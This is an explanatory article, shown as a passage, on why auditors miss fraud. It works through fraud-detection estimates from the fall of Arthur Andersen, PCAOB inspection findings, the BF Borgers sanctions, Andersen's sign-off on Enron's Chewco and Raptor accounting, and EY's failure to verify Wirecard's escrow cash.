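share of frauds detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients

Suppose, with invented figures, that frauds came to light at 30 of every 1,000 former Andersen clients and at 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If both groups really contained 30 frauds per 1,000, normal scrutiny caught 10 out of 30, or a third. The study's actual estimates varied with the definition of fraud:

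| What counts as fraud | Estimated share detected in normal times |
|---|---|
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 29% |
| Corrections of published accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 34% |
| All securities fraud in class actions | 47% |
| SEC accounting and auditing enforcement cases | 52% |

The authors' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They calculate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

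Dyck and colleagues tested the assumption that Andersen's clients, despite Enron, were no more fraudulent than other companies. They compared the two groups before Andersen's collapse on eight measures, including statistical scores that predict manipulation, and found no sign of more fraud at Andersen's clients. The result also held for Texas alone, which they checked because earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients is certainly too strong, but if some stayed hidden, the true detection rate is lower than a third.

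A more serious worry is that suspicion may have led people to allege fraud that had not occurred, as well as to discover fraud that had. The class actions ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had intended to deceive. The researchers left out dismissed suits and settlements below $3 million, which removes many weak claims but perhaps not all. The 10% figure also does not estimate how many accounts are materially misstated, because about 35% of the suits in the original sample concerned companies that had failed to disclose some other illegal conduct. The auction house Sotheby's, for example, had fixed prices without breaking any accounting rule.

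The 29% estimate, the most relevant to auditors, implies that auditors at other companies exposed fraud less than a third as often as auditors at Andersen's former clients did. The new auditors worked under broadly the same standards, so auditors could probably have found much of the fraud that audits normally miss. That weakens the argument that undetected fraud mostly reflects the inherent limits of auditing. Still, not every audit could necessarily do as well for the usual fee. The new firms had no earlier opinions of their own to defend, some charged more where Andersen had served a client for a long time, and outsiders were also looking for the next scandal.

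### What inspection results measure

Inspectors review the auditor's work but don't re-audit the company, so their findings are mainly evidence of unsupported opinions and only indirectly of wrong ones. The PCAOB lists its most serious findings about individual audits in Part I.A of each inspection report. In these cases, the board believes the firm signed without enough appropriate evidence for its opinion on the accounts or on the company's controls over financial reporting.

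In the latest results, published on 13 August 2026, PCAOB inspectors made Part I.A findings in 8% of the Big Four audits they reviewed in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023 (Flook, 2026, *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*). The rates were 5% at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG. At EY, audits with findings fell from 18 of 64 to three of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

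Other auditors did much worse, with rates of 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Its separate inspections of brokerage audits found faults in 66% of those selected in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026).

None of these percentages is a failure rate for all audits. The PCAOB favors risky files, which probably makes the rate higher than it would be in a random sample, but it reads only parts of each file, which lowers the rate. Nobody outside the PCAOB can tell how far the two effects cancel out.

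The percentages are an even weaker guide to how many accounts were wrong. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement, a correction of accounts already published. This is limited reassurance, because accounts are restated only after someone finds the error, and the Andersen evidence suggests that most such errors stay hidden.

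The size of the Big Four's improvement is also disputed. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%, and puts the odds at 1 in 14,000 that chance explains the fall to 8%. It notes that the SEC had cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members, and that the dates of the four inspection reports were spread over nine weeks, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. It suggests that the firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

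The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspections did not become more lenient overall, but inspectors could still have become more lenient towards the Big Four. Better auditing, different file selection and regulatory pressure could each have contributed, and their effects cannot be separated using the published figures.

Inspectors also depend on auditors to keep honest files. In May 2024 the SEC sanctioned BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm with hundreds of listed clients, and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, over audits and reviews used in more than 1,500 filings between January 2021 and June 2023. According to the SEC's order, staff acting on Borgers's instructions copied working papers from earlier engagements, changed the dates and presented them as new work. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place and falsely showed that Borgers and a second reviewer had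 approved the work. More than 500 filings contained audit reports falsely stating that the firm had followed PCAOB standards.

These opinions were unsupported even if the clients' accounts were right, and clients did not have to forge anything to get them. Investors could not have told this from the reports, because clean reports look much the same whoever signs them. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, and both accepted permanent bans from practising as accountants before the SEC. Their clients had to find new auditors and could not include a BF Borgers audit report in any annual report filed after the order.

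## Why did Arthur Andersen sign Enron's accounts?

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, did a great deal of audit work at Enron, whereas BF Borgers did hardly any for the opinions it signed. Andersen knew that much of Enron's accounting was risky and still gave the company a clean opinion every year. Enron began as a Houston pipeline company and became a gas and electricity trader. It was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, less than seven weeks after announcing the first of several large accounting corrections.

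Most of the evidence comes from three investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote *Report of Investigation* as a special committee of Enron's board. Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee and took no part in judging the board. The special committee took its accounting advice from Deloitte, a competitor of Andersen. Andersen showed the special committee some of its working papers but did not let it interview the auditors. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could subpoena documents, but its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), is mainly about the directors. Batson, the bankruptcy court's examiner, had the best access to Andersen's staff, some of whom gave sworn statements. His *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner* (2003) examined whether the evidence would allow a court to hold Andersen liable, but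 left that decision to the courts.

### The 3% rule

A company normally has to consolidate any business it controls, which means adding that business's assets, debts and results to its own accounts. Under US accounting practice in the 1990s, however, a company could leave out a special purpose entity (SPE), even one it had set up and was closely related to. An SPE is a partnership, trust or company created for a narrow task, such as owning one building and leasing it out.

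According to Powers and colleagues, an independent owner had to control the SPE, invest equity worth at least 3% of the SPE's assets, and keep that money at risk throughout. The SEC's staff regarded 3% as a minimum and thought some entities needed more.

If an SPE with $100 million of assets borrows $97 million and raises $3 million from an independent investor, the company behind it can keep the $97 million of debt off its balance sheet. But if the company has secretly promised to return the investor's $3 million, that money is not at risk and all the debt belongs on the company's balance sheet. An auditor therefore had to find out where this small investment came from and who would lose it if the SPE failed.

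Enron had strong reasons to use such entities. Its trading business depended on a good credit rating, and its new projects needed money years before they would earn any. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, management told the board's finance committee in October 2000 that entities outside Enron's accounts held about $27 billion of its $60 billion of assets.

### Chewco

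In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, a Californian public pension fund, each put $250 million into an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. Four years later Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership and needed someone to buy CalPERS's stake in JEDI for $383 million. Enron couldn't find an outside investor, so a new entity called Chewco bought the stake. Michael Kopper, who worked for Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran Chewco.

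To stay off Enron's balance sheet, Chewco needed 3% of $383 million, or about $11.5 million, in independent equity. Powers and colleagues traced its financing at the end of 1997:

- Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
- JEDI, the partnership that Chewco was buying into, lent $132 million.
- The remaining $11.5 million appeared as equity, but Kopper and an associate had put in only about $125,000 of it. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million, under documents that allowed the bank to call the money a loan and Enron to call it equity.

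This double labelling was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI provided. The cash protected that much of Barclays' money, so at most $4.9 million was at risk, or 1.3% of the total. Chewco failed the test from the start, and because JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, Enron should have consolidated both.

Enron did so in November 2001, when it corrected its accounts back to 1997. Chewco and JEDI had the following effect, in millions of dollars:

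| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

The reduction was 27% of reported profit in 1997 and 9% in 2000. An error of a few million dollars in Chewco's equity had kept more than half a billion dollars of debt out of the accounts every year.

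Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress in December 2001 that the firm had known in 1997 that a large financial institution had supplied the $11.4 million, but had not known that anyone had put up cash as security. Andersen's working papers show that it knew of a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, part of which became the security. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether Andersen should have discovered the security when it traced the payment.

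Texas regulators later accused several of the auditors of missing plain warnings. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint* alleges that Thomas Bauer, a partner on the audit, knew that an Enron employee would have an interest in Chewco and had read minutes in which Fastow called Chewco unaffiliated. Bauer allegedly accepted Enron's claim that it had no access to Chewco's documents, although he had reviewed agreements that gave it access. The complaint also alleges that the working papers recorded no tests of whether Chewco could stay off the balance sheet. These are accusations, which the auditors could contest at a hearing. If they are true, Enron deceived Andersen about Chewco, and Andersen also did too little work to support its opinion.

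### Hedging with Enron's own shares

Fastow also ran two investment partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron while he was its finance chief. The first deal involved Enron's stake in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Enron had paid $10 million for the shares, which had risen to about $300 million, and had already counted the gain as profit. To avoid reporting a loss if the price fell, Enron arranged a hedge, a contract under which another party would bear the loss. That party was an SPE that held mostly Enron shares, with outside equity from LJM1.

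Enron expanded the idea in 2000 with four SPEs called the Raptors. LJM2 put $30 million into each, and Enron, with Andersen's agreement, treated this money as the independent equity. Within six months each Raptor paid LJM2 about $40 million, so LJM2 had recovered its investment at a profit before the hedging began. This left the Raptors with little except Enron shares and rights to receive them.

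Suppose Enron owns an investment worth $100 million, and a Raptor holding $100 million of Enron shares promises to cover any loss on the investment. If the investment falls to $40 million, Enron reports a loss of $60 million and a gain of $60 million from the Raptor, so its profit does not change. But the Raptor can pay only with shares that Enron gave it, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss. If Enron's share price has also halved, the Raptor has $50 million and owes $60 million, so Enron can no longer justify the gain it reported.

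The board had been told this when its finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000. Enron's corporate secretary noted that the deal "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning swings in reported profit and loss. Management also told the committee that Andersen was comfortable with the deal.

For a while the method worked. Powers and colleagues calculated that the Raptors supplied $532 million of the $650 million pre-tax profit that Enron reported for the second half of 2000. From July 2000 to September 2001, Enron's reported earnings were almost $1 billion too high. By March 2001 both the investments and Enron's shares had fallen in value, and two Raptors could not pay what they owed. Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by giving the Raptors rights to another $800 million of its shares. It closed the Raptors in September, and on 16 October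 it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity.

About $1 billion of that reduction corrected a basic error. Enron had promised shares to the Raptors in return for IOUs and counted the IOUs as assets, which increased its equity. US rules generally required a company that issued shares for an IOU to subtract the IOU from equity until it was paid. Enron said in November 2001 that only $172 million of the error was in its audited balance sheet for 2000, and that the other $828 million entered its unaudited quarterly accounts in March 2001. Enron's accountants told Powers and colleagues that Andersen had approved the March entry, but Andersen apparently disputed this. Andersen required Enron to reverse the treatment that September.

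### What Andersen knew before 2001

Andersen's first recorded concession to Enron came in the 1997 audit. Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's reported profit of $105 million by $51 million, almost half. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen waived them as immaterial. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress that Enron had taken unusual charges that year, so the audit team had compared the $51 million with "normalised" earnings, which exclude such charges, and found that it was less than 8% of them. Auditors do sometimes use this benchmark when a year is abnormal. But investors saw a profit of $105 million, and using the larger figure spared Andersen a dispute with its client. Enron recorded the adjustments when it restated its accounts in 2001.

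Enron also counted some increases in its own share price as profit, which accounting rules generally forbid. JEDI held 12 million Enron shares, and in 1996 Enron and Andersen had apparently developed a formula for how much of their rise Enron could report. Andersen's working papers show $126 million of such gains in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron left out its loss of about $90 million. Enron's accountants said Andersen had advised this. Powers and colleagues found no basis for treating the gains and losses differently.

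By 1999 Andersen's partners were frank about the risks among themselves. David Duncan, who led the Enron team, wrote on his notes for a February 1999 briefing of Enron's audit committee that Andersen was "on board" with the company's practices but that "many push limits". Bauer later confirmed, through his lawyer, that the committee had heard this. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that he did not recall the phrase and that Andersen usually expressed comfort. In its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000, Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category, partly because of "Form over substance transactions."

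In May 1999, Benjamin Neuhausen of Andersen's Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting, wrote to Duncan that the proposal to let Fastow run LJM1 was "terrible from a business point of view" and asked why any director would approve it. Duncan replied that he "couldn't agree more", and that Andersen would insist on approval from Enron's chief executive and board. The board approved it with little debate. Making the directors responsible for the conflict of interest was reasonable, but Batson found no evidence that Andersen had told them how strongly its own experts objected.

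Andersen also helped design the deals. According to Enron's records, it paid Andersen $5.7 million between 1997 and 2001 for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, in addition to ordinary audit fees. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for work on the Raptors. It assisted with and approved all six accounting techniques that Batson identified, which together produced virtually all of Enron's $979 million profit for 2000 and kept about $8.6 billion of debt off its balance sheet.

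The auditors did sometimes object. One of the six techniques involved "prepays", in which Enron took a large sum in advance for future deliveries of gas or other commodities and reported it as cash from operations, although the deals worked like loans. Prepays accounted for all of Enron's $1.2 billion of operating cash flow in 1999. Before Enron issued its accounts for 1999 and again for 2000, Andersen suggested that it disclose the effect of the prepays. Management refused both times. Andersen then found a reason, as it had in 1997, why the problem did not affect its opinion. It decided that the accounts would not be materially misleading without the disclosure.

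### February and March 2001

On 5 February 2001, shortly before Andersen signed its opinion on the 2000 accounts, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them, Michael Jones, summarised the discussion in an email the next day. They talked at length about the LJM deals, Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from the LJM partnerships, and whether the accounts disclosed enough. They also discussed Enron's dependence on closing deals to meet its financial targets, and a part of its earnings that Jones called "intelligent gambling". They concluded that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk, and kept Enron as a client.

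Jones also recorded a discussion of fees. The partners thought Enron's fees to Andersen could foreseeably reach $100 million a year, and that they should be more concerned about the nature of the fees than their size.

Duncan's team had brought a draft slide for Enron's audit committee to that meeting. According to Batson, the draft described the judgements needed to apply accounting rules to Enron's structured deals as "extreme". The version the committee saw on 12 February used "significant" instead, though Duncan may still have said "extreme" aloud, since the word appears in notes related to the meeting. Andersen had also calculated internally how much the LJM deals and other aggressive techniques contributed to Enron's profit and cash flow, but it did not give the committee those figures. Duncan told the committee that Andersen had reviewed whether the required related-party disclosures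 were adequate, and that it would issue a clean opinion. Several committee members later testified that Andersen had never told them how large the risky transactions were.

The audit committee existed to hear such concerns, and US auditing standards required the auditor to make sure the committee knew the effect of controversial accounting policies. The members shared some of the blame. Jaedicke rarely had contact with Andersen outside official meetings, and the other members whom Senate investigators interviewed had never contacted the firm about Enron outside those meetings. But being told that complicated deals required "significant" judgement gave directors much less information than the 14 partners had.

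Carl Bass, another member of the Professional Standards Group, had objected to the accounting for several Enron deals since 1999. In emails that Congress later published, he complained that one deal seemed to have no substance. His group only gave advice, and the partners who served Enron overruled him more than once. He also complained that the Houston team was telling Enron which of Andersen's experts had raised objections. In February 2001 Berardino visited Enron's headquarters, and in March Andersen removed Bass from Enron matters at Enron's request. Enron's directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about the visit or the removal.

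Bass had worked on the 1997 audits, and the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy named him among the accountants it accused over Chewco, so he was not simply the one auditor who got Enron right. His removal matters because it shows that Enron could influence which of Andersen's experts reviewed its accounting.

### Andersen's reply

Andersen responded to the special committee's findings the day after their release. In Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), the firm said that its chief executive had acknowledged an error of judgement about one partnership, and that Enron had withheld necessary information about another. It maintained that it had conducted the audit "with rigor" and in full compliance with professional standards. It also said that it had not completed an audit of Enron's 2001 accounts, and that it had opposed the message of the press release announcing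 the October losses.

Berardino testified that Andersen had been wrong in 1999 to conclude that the special-purpose entity in the Rhythms deal met the requirements for staying off Enron's balance sheet. Correcting this error reduced Enron's profit by $95 million for 1999 and $8 million for 2000. Enron had withheld information about a separate partnership, Chewco.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, Andersen spokesman Charlie Leonard objected that Enron's board had picked the investigators, that their conclusions were "extremely self-serving", and that they had rebuffed Andersen's offers of information. His first objection has some merit, because a board under suspicion gains if others share the blame. But the investigators also criticised the board severely, and Batson, whom Enron's directors did not choose, reached similar conclusions about Andersen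 with better evidence.

The statement is most persuasive on Chewco and on timing, since most of the $1 billion equity error arose after the last audit. It is weakest on the Raptors, because Andersen had helped design them and had audited and signed the accounts that included their contribution to the 2000 profit.

### Was it the money?

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Batson puts the total at $47.9 million, up from $26.5 million in 1998. He found that most of the fees came from auditing and from advice on SPEs, so audit and consulting were less separate than in the Senate figures. In October 1999 an Andersen executive congratulated the Enron team on "unbelievable results" after Enron became the firm's largest client by a wide margin. At least 86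 Andersen accountants had left to work for Enron since 1989.

Enron's large fees gave Andersen a motive to sign, but many honest auditors have the same motive. Bass's removal is better evidence of commercial influence, because Enron asked for it and Andersen agreed. The pattern of dissent also fits a commercial explanation. Neuhausen and Bass, who objected most sharply, belonged to the technical group, while the partners responsible for Enron found ways to approve its deals. But specialists whose job is to look for problems usually sound more critical than the people who have to reach a decision, whoever is paying.

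Some evidence also weighs against the simplest explanation, that Andersen knowingly sold a false opinion. No published document shows a partner saying that the firm should accept wrong accounting to keep the fees. Enron's fees were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and a scandal could destroy the firm. This argument is stronger for Andersen as a whole than for Duncan, whose career depended far more on Enron. The partners who met in February may also have believed the reason they recorded, that they had the risk under control.

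Andersen signed partly because Enron withheld facts from it. Several Andersen accountants told Batson that Enron's officers had concealed side agreements guaranteeing investors their money back, and that Andersen would have rejected the accounting had it known. Batson accepted that the officers had deceived Andersen, but thought a court could find that Andersen had overlooked obvious risks of such deception. Concealment cannot explain why Andersen accepted the accounting for the Raptors, because it knew that Enron's own shares supported them.

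Andersen's focus on the wording of the rules explains more. US accounting rules were detailed, and Andersen helped Enron build deals that satisfied their wording, or arguably did, while the accounts gave a false picture of the business. An auditor could sincerely believe that this was the job. But in *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court had held that following accounting rules was persuasive but not conclusive evidence, and that the critical test was whether the accounts as a whole fairly presented the company's position. In any case, Batson concluded that many of Enron's important SPE deals broke the rules, so formal compliance is an incomplete defence.

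Every other pressure was more dangerous because the technical group could be overruled. If Bass had been able to veto an accounting treatment, Duncan could not have approved it, whether his motive was money, loyalty to the client or honest disagreement. Andersen was also checking structures it had helped to create, so even if it had given that advice for free, objecting would have meant admitting the advice was wrong.

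Andersen's partners most likely persuaded themselves to accept accounting they knew to be aggressive, in a firm where the people serving a client could overrule the people checking its accounting against the rules. The fees probably made this easier, and Bass's removal is hard to explain without commercial pressure. But we cannot tell from one case how Andersen would have judged the same deals for a small client, and researchers have had to compare many companies to learn whether Andersen was worse than its rivals.

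### The shredding and the criminal case

The criminal case against Andersen was about the destruction of documents, and none of the charges concerned its audit opinions. On 12 October 2001, as trouble at Enron grew, Andersen lawyer Nancy Temple emailed a reminder of the firm's document policy, which was to keep final working papers and discard drafts and other material. On 23 October, after the SEC had begun an informal inquiry, Duncan told the Enron team to follow the policy. Staff then shredded large quantities of paper and deleted many files. They stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

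Andersen itself disclosed that documents had been destroyed. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002), the investigating committee credited the firm for this but condemned the shredding because, in its view, investigators were obviously going to want the documents soon. Duncan, whom Andersen had dismissed in January 2002, pleaded guilty to obstruction in April and testified against the firm. He later withdrew the plea.

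Prosecutors charged Andersen in March 2002 with corruptly persuading its staff to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. A Houston jury convicted the firm on 15 June, after ten days of deliberation. Jurors told reporters that they had relied on an email from Temple rather than on the shredding. In it, she proposed changes to Duncan's memo about Enron's October press release, including removing words suggesting that Andersen thought the release misleading.

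The judge fined Andersen $500,000, a trivial sum for a firm of its size, but the indictment and conviction did far more damage. Clients had been leaving since the scandal broke, and many more left after the indictment. SEC rules bar a convicted felon from auditing listed companies, so Andersen agreed to give up that work by 31 August 2002. It had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, most of whom had never worked on Enron. That summer, Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which among other things restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit.

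The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005, in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that persuading someone to withhold documents can be innocent, as when a lawyer advises a client to keep privileged papers from the government. The crime therefore required the persuader to know the conduct was wrong. The instructions also wrongly allowed a conviction even if Andersen had no particular official proceeding in mind.

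The court overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury had applied the wrong legal test. It did not find Andersen innocent, and prosecutors could have tried the firm again, but they dropped the case later that year. No criminal court ever decided whether Andersen had enough evidence to sign Enron's accounts. The reversal came almost three years after the firm had stopped auditing listed companies.

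## Why did EY sign Wirecard's accounts for a decade?

Arthur Andersen knew about the Enron deals it approved, but EY appears to have known much less about Wirecard, a payments company based near Munich. EY gave Wirecard clean opinions for almost a decade, including on accounts that listed hundreds of millions of euros in bank deposits that did not exist. Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's leading share index, in 2018, when it was worth up to €24 billion. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist.

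### Half the revenue and all the profit

A shop that takes cards needs an acquirer, a company that collects its card payments and passes on the money minus a fee. In countries where Wirecard had no licence to do this, it claimed to refer shops to local partners that processed the payments and shared the fees, an arrangement it called third-party acquiring. Its main partners were Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines. On paper, the business brought in half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profit, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. In September 2026 the presiding judge in the trial of three former Wirecard managers said there was no indication that the business had ever existed, as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reported.

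Wirecard's bookkeeping made the missing money easier to explain. Suppose shops paid €100 in fees and the partner's commission was €60. Wirecard recorded revenue of €100, a cost of €60 and a claim of €40 on the partner. The partner supposedly paid the €40 into an escrow account, where a trustee held it for Wirecard, rather than to Wirecard directly. The escrow money served as security for Wirecard's promise to cover the partners' losses when shoppers reversed their payments. Auditors normally worry when a company reports profits but receives little cash, but the escrow arrangement gave Wirecard a business reason for it.

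KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), which Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned, covers the partners' money from 2016 to 2018. KPMG used bank statements to trace €85 million into Wirecard's own bank accounts. About €1 billion more had supposedly gone into escrow, but KPMG had only the trustee's confirmations as evidence.

The profits were also suspiciously high. The Financial Times, which had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015, calculated from internal documents that one partner handled €4.2 billion of Wirecard's €62 billion in payments in 2016 but produced more profit than all the rest. Each euro this partner processed was, on average, more than 13 times as profitable as a euro processed elsewhere. EY presumably had the figures to make the same comparison. KPMG found that EY had fully included the Dubai and Dublin subsidiaries, which recorded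 much of this business, in its audits of the group accounts, although the newspaper had alleged that the group auditor did not audit them.

### From the shops to the bank

To accept the escrow balance, an auditor had to believe four separate claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Shops took card payments through the partners | Screenshots of payment volumes and minutes of quarterly meetings | The partners and Wirecard |
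| The partners owed Wirecard a share of the fees | Quarterly statements and year-end confirmations | The partners |
| The partners paid that share into escrow | A quarterly total, with no individual payments | The trustee |
| A bank held the money | Confirmations and copied documents | The trustee and Wirecard |

For most of this period the trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services in Singapore, and the money was supposedly at OCBC, a bank there. None of the evidence in the table came directly from OCBC or a shop.

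Comparing Wirecard's ledger with the trustee's letters could not expose the problem because the two always agreed. KPMG found that each quarter Wirecard's bookkeepers adjusted the ledger to match the total the trustee had confirmed, using a single entry instead of recording individual payments into escrow. Wirecard's subsidiaries did compare the partners' statements with payment data, but that data came from the partners' own systems.

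A letter from OCBC would have been much better evidence than one from Citadelle, because OCBC would have held the account and Citadelle could know the balance only from OCBC's records. Citadelle also worked for Wirecard, and Wirecard gave KPMG no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability or possible conflicts of interest before appointing it. A fraudster may need only one dishonest person to get a false letter from a trustee, but a false letter from a bank is harder to get if the auditor writes directly to the department that handles such requests.

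Invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that the money is fictitious, and that trustees and banks always confirm money that is real. If the money is fictitious, a trustee chosen by the fraudsters confirms it 80% of the time, and a bank that the auditor contacts directly confirms it 2% of the time. A letter from the trustee then lowers the auditor's estimate from 5% to about 4%, while a letter from the bank lowers it to about 0.1%.

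Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting at Würzburg, said in The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* that an auditor needs full control over how confirmations are delivered. Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai business and became the main prosecution witness, later testified that he had made false bank statements and balance confirmations himself. These went to Citadelle, which sent them on to EY, so EY received them from outside Wirecard.

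### The trustee's accidental answer

EY came close to discovering the fraud while auditing the 2015 accounts, in which Wirecard claimed that Citadelle held about €150 million. In February and March 2016, EY asked Citadelle to confirm the balances for the whole group and give a figure for each company. Citadelle's director, Shan Rajaratnam, replied that at the end of 2015 it had held "no monies of Wirecard AG or any of its subsidiaries", according to an Irish Times article based on court testimony and documents that the Financial Times had reviewed.

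On 29 March EY emailed Wirecard asking it to "clarify the matter". Wirecard's head of accounting, Stephan von Erffa, replied that the trustee had been referring only to "direct cash", not "trustee cash". He added that EY would surely receive a second confirmation, because Citadelle always dealt with these requests in two departments. Citadelle emailed Wirecard the same day to say that it did hold the €150 million, and Rajaratnam then confirmed this to EY.

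A senior Wirecard finance employee later told prosecutors that they did not know what "direct cash" meant. Bellenhaus testified that the first reply had "caused a lot of action" inside the company because it threatened to expose the fraud. He has an interest in cooperating with prosecutors, but the emails independently support the main sequence of events. Singapore police later charged Rajaratnam with falsifying documents about the escrow accounts.

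A trustee could innocently misunderstand such a question, since money held in trust does not belong to the trustee. But EY had asked about the whole group, and Rajaratnam had explicitly denied holding money for any part of it. EY then let Wirecard explain away evidence against itself. The second confirmation came from the same person as the first and contradicted it, so EY needed evidence from someone else, most obviously OCBC, to decide between them.

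### Did bank secrecy prevent EY from asking?

EY did not check the balances directly with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, according to people with first-hand knowledge cited by The Irish Times. Another person, briefed on the details, said Wirecard had no banking relationship with OCBC and the trustee had no escrow account there. EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws required it to rely on information from the trustee.

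Secrecy laws do not explain why EY never asked OCBC, even if they could explain why OCBC would have refused to answer. Bank secrecy protects the customer, who can normally agree to disclosure. EY could have asked Wirecard to get Citadelle's written consent, or to move some of the money to a bank that would confirm it. If Wirecard had refused, EY would have had grounds for a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. Even if EY was right about the law, it had no good reason to treat a letter from the trustee as equivalent to one from the bank.

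### Press allegations and the 2018 audit

In January 2019 the Financial Times began reporting on suspected false accounting at Wirecard's subsidiaries in Singapore. Christian Orth, EY Germany's professional practice director, later told a committee of the German parliament that EY had responded by assigning more staff and hours to the 2018 audit. EY concluded that the wrongdoing was limited to individuals in Singapore and found no evidence against top managers in Germany, according to The National.

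EY therefore gave the 2018 accounts a clean opinion, with added wording about the Singapore case. Orth called the wording very unusual and said it signalled EY's concern to the public. But it directed readers to the Singapore subsidiaries, not to the escrow accounts, where the largest false figures were. Markus Födisch, the judge in the criminal trial, has said the fraud would have come to light more than a year earlier if EY had handled things differently.

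The next allegations came in October 2019, when the Financial Times published internal documents that listed 34 customers of one partner. Eight had shut down before the period in question, and 15 told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of other merchants. At the end of that month, its supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate.

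### What KPMG could and could not establish

Although KPMG had six months and a narrower, more sceptical brief than an auditor's, it reported on 27 April 2020 that it could not determine whether the partners' revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. The partners would not cooperate fully, and Wirecard delivered some documents months late and others not at all. Citadelle had ended its contract with Wirecard in late 2019 and, according to Wirecard, no longer answered requests. Almost everything KPMG received was an electronic copy that it could not authenticate.

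Some of the evidence was contradictory. Wirecard told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its meetings with the partners in 2016 and 2017. EY then supplied minutes of those meetings four days before KPMG finished its report.

KPMG also obtained more than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019 and compared them with the partners' statements. The differences ranged from zero to 0.017%, and KPMG had so far found nothing that cast serious doubt on the data. If the judge is right that there was no third-party business, someone fabricated both sets of figures so that they matched.

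KPMG was more critical of Wirecard's decision to classify the escrow money as cash. KPMG explained that under international accounting rules, cash must be available at any time without penalty. Wirecard would have incurred a penalty for withdrawing the money, and in 2016 it would also have needed the partner's consent. Wirecard produced a draft expert opinion in its favour, and KPMG accepted that the rules left room for interpretation. EY could have examined the classification without detecting any forgery, because the restrictions were in the contracts.

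KPMG's complaints show how little of the evidence came from anyone independent of Wirecard, its partners and its trustee. They do not in themselves mean that EY broke auditing standards, because, as KPMG stressed, a forensic investigation sometimes demands stronger evidence than an audit. KPMG gave no opinion on the accounts or on EY's audits.

### How the fraud came out

In early 2020 EY learned that the escrow accounts had moved from Singapore to the Philippines. A new trustee, an Asian law firm, had taken over from Citadelle and supposedly put the money in two other banks. "That's when the fire alarm went off for me," Orth told the parliamentary committee, as The National reported. The Wirecard management board's resolution appointing the law firm is dated 20 February 2020, about three months after the handover.

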